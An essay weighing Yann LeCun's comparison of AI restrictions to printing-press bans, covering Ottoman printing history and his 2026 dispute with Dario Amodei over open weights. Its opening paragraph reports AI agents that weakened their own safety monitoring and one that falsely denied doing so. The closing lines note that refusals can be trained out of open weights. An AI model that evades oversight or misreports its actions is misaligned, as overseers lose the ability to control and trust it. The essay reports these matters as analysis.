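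Companies have since deployed AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some have done things nobody asked them to do. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October 2026. Days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

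These cases do not show that AI systems want power, and LeCun still describes AI as another set of tools. They also fit his picture of engineers finding and fixing faults. But a printing press has never interfered with the people inspecting it, so the comparison fails in this respect even if all the incidents were minor.

### Six months without a stronger model

Even if AI were exactly like printing, it would not follow that the proposed pause was a mistake, because the signatories did not ask anyone to stop using the technology. A closer parallel would be a request in 1456 that nobody spend the next six months building a press more powerful than those in Mainz, while every existing press kept working. That request would hardly have delayed the Enlightenment, though it would have been pointless, since a faster press posed no new kind of danger.

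Ng came close to conceding this. He said that if human-level AI was perhaps fifty years away, it was hard to see how a six-month pause would help. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see how a pause would do much damage. Ng still thought it would, because a better model than GPT-4 would improve applications in education and health care that were already helping people. VentureBeat attributes that remark to LeCun, but the transcript shows that Ng made it.

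LeCun's distinction between research and products is also in tension with his charge of obscurantism. He told Ng that when OpenAI built GPT-4, it was no longer doing research but developing a product, and revealing nothing about how it worked. By his standard, governments may regulate this work. He wanted them to step in when a product reached the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, whereas the letter's signatories wanted to stop the training beforehand. But drug regulators also decide whether a company may begin testing on people, so his example allows for earlier control.

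The better objection is that a short pause might not stay short. Aaronson asked the signatories when, if ever, they would know it was safe to resume, and why the same caution would not apply forever. The history of printing partly supports him. Francis I soon suspended his ban on printing, but the French crown continued to control the book trade for more than two centuries after his death.

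## How has LeCun used the comparison since?

LeCun has turned the joke into an argument he makes repeatedly. During 2023 he mostly replaced the Catholic Church with the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned the printing press and fell behind Europe. That history is shakier than he suggests, because nobody has found such a ban. By 2026 he was aiming the comparison more at people who wanted to limit access to finished models than at people who wanted to pause training. Printing is a better comparison for a dispute about access than for one about training.

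### From the Church to the Ottomans

Printing spread across Europe regardless of what some churchmen thought of it, so readers of the 1440 post can only imagine what a halt would have done. The Ottomans, however, had no Turkish-language press until the eighteenth century. According to *Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*, LeCun argues that they therefore missed the Renaissance, the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment, and could not catch up once they noticed. He applies this lesson to international competition, arguing that if Western countries stopped AI research, China, Russia and others would carry on.

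A month after he first used the Ottoman example, LeCun repeated it and cited an economic history article. In August 2023 he argued against calls to ban AI in content creation, and in November he backed the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, who had blamed the Ottoman Empire's decline on its ban on the printing press. By early 2024 he was making the argument in television and podcast interviews.

The article he cited, *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012), tries to explain why the Ottomans adopted gunpowder quickly but waited nearly three centuries to approve printing Turkish in Arabic script. It argues that sultans needed religious scholars to persuade people that the sultan had a right to rule and collect taxes. The scholars had this influence because they controlled teaching, which was largely oral. If people could learn from cheap books, the scholars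 would lose influence and taxes would become harder to collect. Guns did not pose this problem, and they strengthened the army.

Coşgel and colleagues put this into a simple model, in which the ruler's revenue is

β₀S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here S₀ is what the society produces without the new technology, and β₀ is the basic share the ruler can collect. θ measures how freely people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) to the level that raises output most. γ is negative if the technology weakens the ruler's authority. If γ is only slightly negative, the growth in output outweighs the lost authority, and the ruler allows unrestricted use. If γ is below −1, his best choice is to ban the technology. In between, his revenue is highest at θ = −1/γ. For example, if printing could triple output and γ is −0.5, he would allow only enough printing to double output.

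The model shows how a ruler could gain by blocking something that would make his country richer, which is LeCun's point. But the article cautions against explanations based on religious conservatism or "obscurantist thought", and obscurantism is LeCun's usual charge. It also says that the Catholic Church restricted heretical works but never banned printing outright, so the article he cited for the Ottoman version of the comparison contradicts his 1440 post.

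### Did any sultan ban printing?

In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, with death as the penalty. Coşgel and colleagues accept that nobody has shown the decree to be authentic. A writer named Mystakidis mentioned it in a Turkish historical journal in 1911. Five years later, Efdaleddin Bey replied in the same journal that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen one.

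The historian Kathryn Schwartz goes further in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), which treats the ban as a rumour that began in early modern Europe, passed to Ottoman writers in the nineteenth century and became accepted as history in the twentieth. In a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she says the surviving sources do not support the claim that there was a ban. She thinks European scholars wanted to explain why the Ottomans seemed inferior. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question assumes that printing should have changed their society as it changed Europe's.

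Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, shares the doubts about the ban but still thinks the question is worth asking. Both sultans had a reputation for favouring learning, and a decree of 1485 could hardly have stayed in force across such a large empire for over two centuries. One historian has traced the story to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who seems to have relied on rumour. Ayalon also doubts that scribes blocked the press. The usual evidence is a visitor's claim that Istanbul had 80,000 copyists, but Ayalon calculates that this would make about one breadwinner in three a scribe or bookmaker.

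The Ottomans did not ban every press. Jewish exiles from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the mid-1490s. An Armenian press followed in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. In Aleppo, Christians printed a book of psalms in Arabic script in 1706. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?*, a 2025 article, describes receipts for the poll tax on non-Muslims that someone printed from blocks in Arabic script in the 1690s. The receipts may have been official or forged.

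Coşgel and colleagues still believe that some restriction existed for Muslims. When Sultan Ahmed III allowed a Turkish press in 1727, he promised in his edict that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. This wording suggests that a prohibition was ending, though a ruler might use such language to announce any novelty. Their model can also explain the minority presses, because policing one alphabet is easier than reading every book.

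### The press that few people copied

The 1727 permit, granted to Ibrahim Müteferrika, provides a rough test of LeCun's claim. If a ban had been holding back a great demand for books, printing should have grown quickly once the sultan lifted it. Müteferrika published his first book, a two-volume dictionary, in 1729. By Ayalon's count, he had produced sixteen books, about 10,000 copies in all, when he died in the 1740s, and printers in Istanbul added only eight titles by 1800. European printers had issued some 30,000 titles, in perhaps fifteen to twenty million copies, within fifty years of Gutenberg.

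*Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans* puts Müteferrika's unsold stock at about 3,000 copies when he died, without giving a source. If that is right, he sold most of what he printed, but slowly. The essay attributes the slow sales to high prices and weak demand. In Europe, religious quarrels had created a huge market for pamphlets, but Ottoman publishing did not boom until the political debates after the 1908 revolution.

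However, Müteferrika never printed Muslim religious books, which might have sold best. According to Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025), historians disagree about whether the authorities forbade Müteferrika to print them or he preferred subjects such as history, geography and language. He had strong official support for what he did print. If the authorities did forbid religious books, his modest sales are weak evidence of what a free press would have achieved.

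LeCun's claim that the delay harmed the Ottomans is better supported. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* describes research on Central and Eastern Europe that links Ottoman rule to lower levels of education and skill, partly through the late spread of printing. The researchers regard the press as necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy. So the Ottomans probably lost something by printing late, even if no sultan forbade it. But if they printed late mainly because few people wanted printed books, their history is a poor guide to AI, which is in high demand. It is also a poor guide to a six-month pause, since their delay lasted centuries.

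### From pausing training to limiting access

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking at VivaTech in Paris, compared the decision to banning the printing press and called it a medieval way of keeping people stupid. He said the press had let everyone read the Bible and spread knowledge, and that generative AI does the same. He summed up his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

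LeCun was defending access to Anthropic's products, but he also blamed Anthropic. In a conversation with the journalist Steven Levy at the same fair, he accused companies like it of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal. He thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people could be trusted to control AI, and he played down the security risks by noting that engineers had dealt with the spam and scams that email brought. Others thought Anthropic had helped bring the export ban on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words in the company's 2026 statements concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

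LeCun gave a fuller version of the argument in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He said that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own those assistants, cultures, languages and democracy will suffer, because every AI system is biased. In his view, people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He was promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries would jointly train a model while keeping their own data at home.

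He then turned to the fifteenth century, saying that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the use of the printing press to control what people could read. He called it medieval obscurantism. He thought people had greatly overstated the danger that AI would help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This argument is more developed than the 1440 post, and it concerns access to AI rather than how fast companies train new models.

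The Catholic Church itself had joined the debate by then. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI, and presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Leo wrote that technology is not in itself an enemy of humanity. He asked governments to regulate AI companies and protect workers, and he wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions about weapons. Pope Leo X took a similar position on printing in 1515.

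### The quarrel with Dario Amodei

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems at a much lower cost, and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against limits on open weights, which Anthropic did not sign.

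Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about terrorists and would only shield American AI companies from competition. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

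Masnick (2026) was unconvinced. His headline begins *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* and ends "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." The tests are the strongest grounds for this suspicion. Amodei himself says it is very difficult to put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. A strict test might therefore block the most capable open models while passing closed models with the same abilities. Amodei answers that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, rather than anyone deciding in advance.

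In the autumn the argument returned to the speed of AI development, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the need for a slower pace. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded". LeCun gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October. 박 (2026), in the Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that an AI takeover is science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's systems mostly replay what people already know, and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly. He also said that with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet. These arguments were about engineering, and he did not mention the printing press.

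LeCun used the comparison again on 22 November, when he replied on X to a video of Amodei testifying to Congress. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post. LeCun accused Amodei of having exaggerated the risks of AI ever since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. He called this a new form of medieval obscurantism and likened it to the Ottomans "banning the printing press for Arabic" to keep control of dogma. Specifying Arabic makes this more accurate than saying the Ottomans banned the press altogether. The post had nearly a million views by the next morning.

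The video was more than three years old. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese article, traces it to a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, where Amodei warned that a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands". The article also partly supports LeCun's remark about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first released only a smaller version because it feared the model would be used to produce large amounts of fake news. When Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of the models' writing out of ten, the full version scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so holding back the largest model had achieved little. This makes the warning about GPT-2 look exaggerated, but it isn't evidence that Amodei wanted to outlaw open models.

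LeCun's Ottoman comparison also wrongly puts Amodei in the sultan's role. A sultan could forbid things, but Amodei can only lobby a government, as the scribes and scholars did in the traditional story. That government had restricted Anthropic's products in June. Anthropic does gain commercially if open competitors face more rules, and it had sold shares to the public days before LeCun's post. LeCun also has interests in the matter, as chairman of AMI Labs and a promoter of Project Tapestry.

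### A better fit for access

A published model resembles a printed book in ways that a training run does not. Copies are cheap, the owner can use one without permission, and the publisher cannot recall it. The controls that the Church actually imposed also dealt with distribution. Amodei's tests before release are a form of pre-publication licensing, like Leo X's decree of 1515. The American rule on who could use Mythos and Fable is closer to the Index of 1564, which required laypeople to get permission to read the Bible in their own language. Someone who thinks the Church's controls were wrong has a reason to be suspicious of the modern ones, whereas the pause letter would not have changed access to existing models.

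The comparison is weaker where a model can do more than inform. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. People cannot counter a virus by publishing a reply, as they can with a harmful book. LeCun does not believe that AI gives attackers so much help, and the history of printing cannot show whether he is right. He also told his audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. That protects the public only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.
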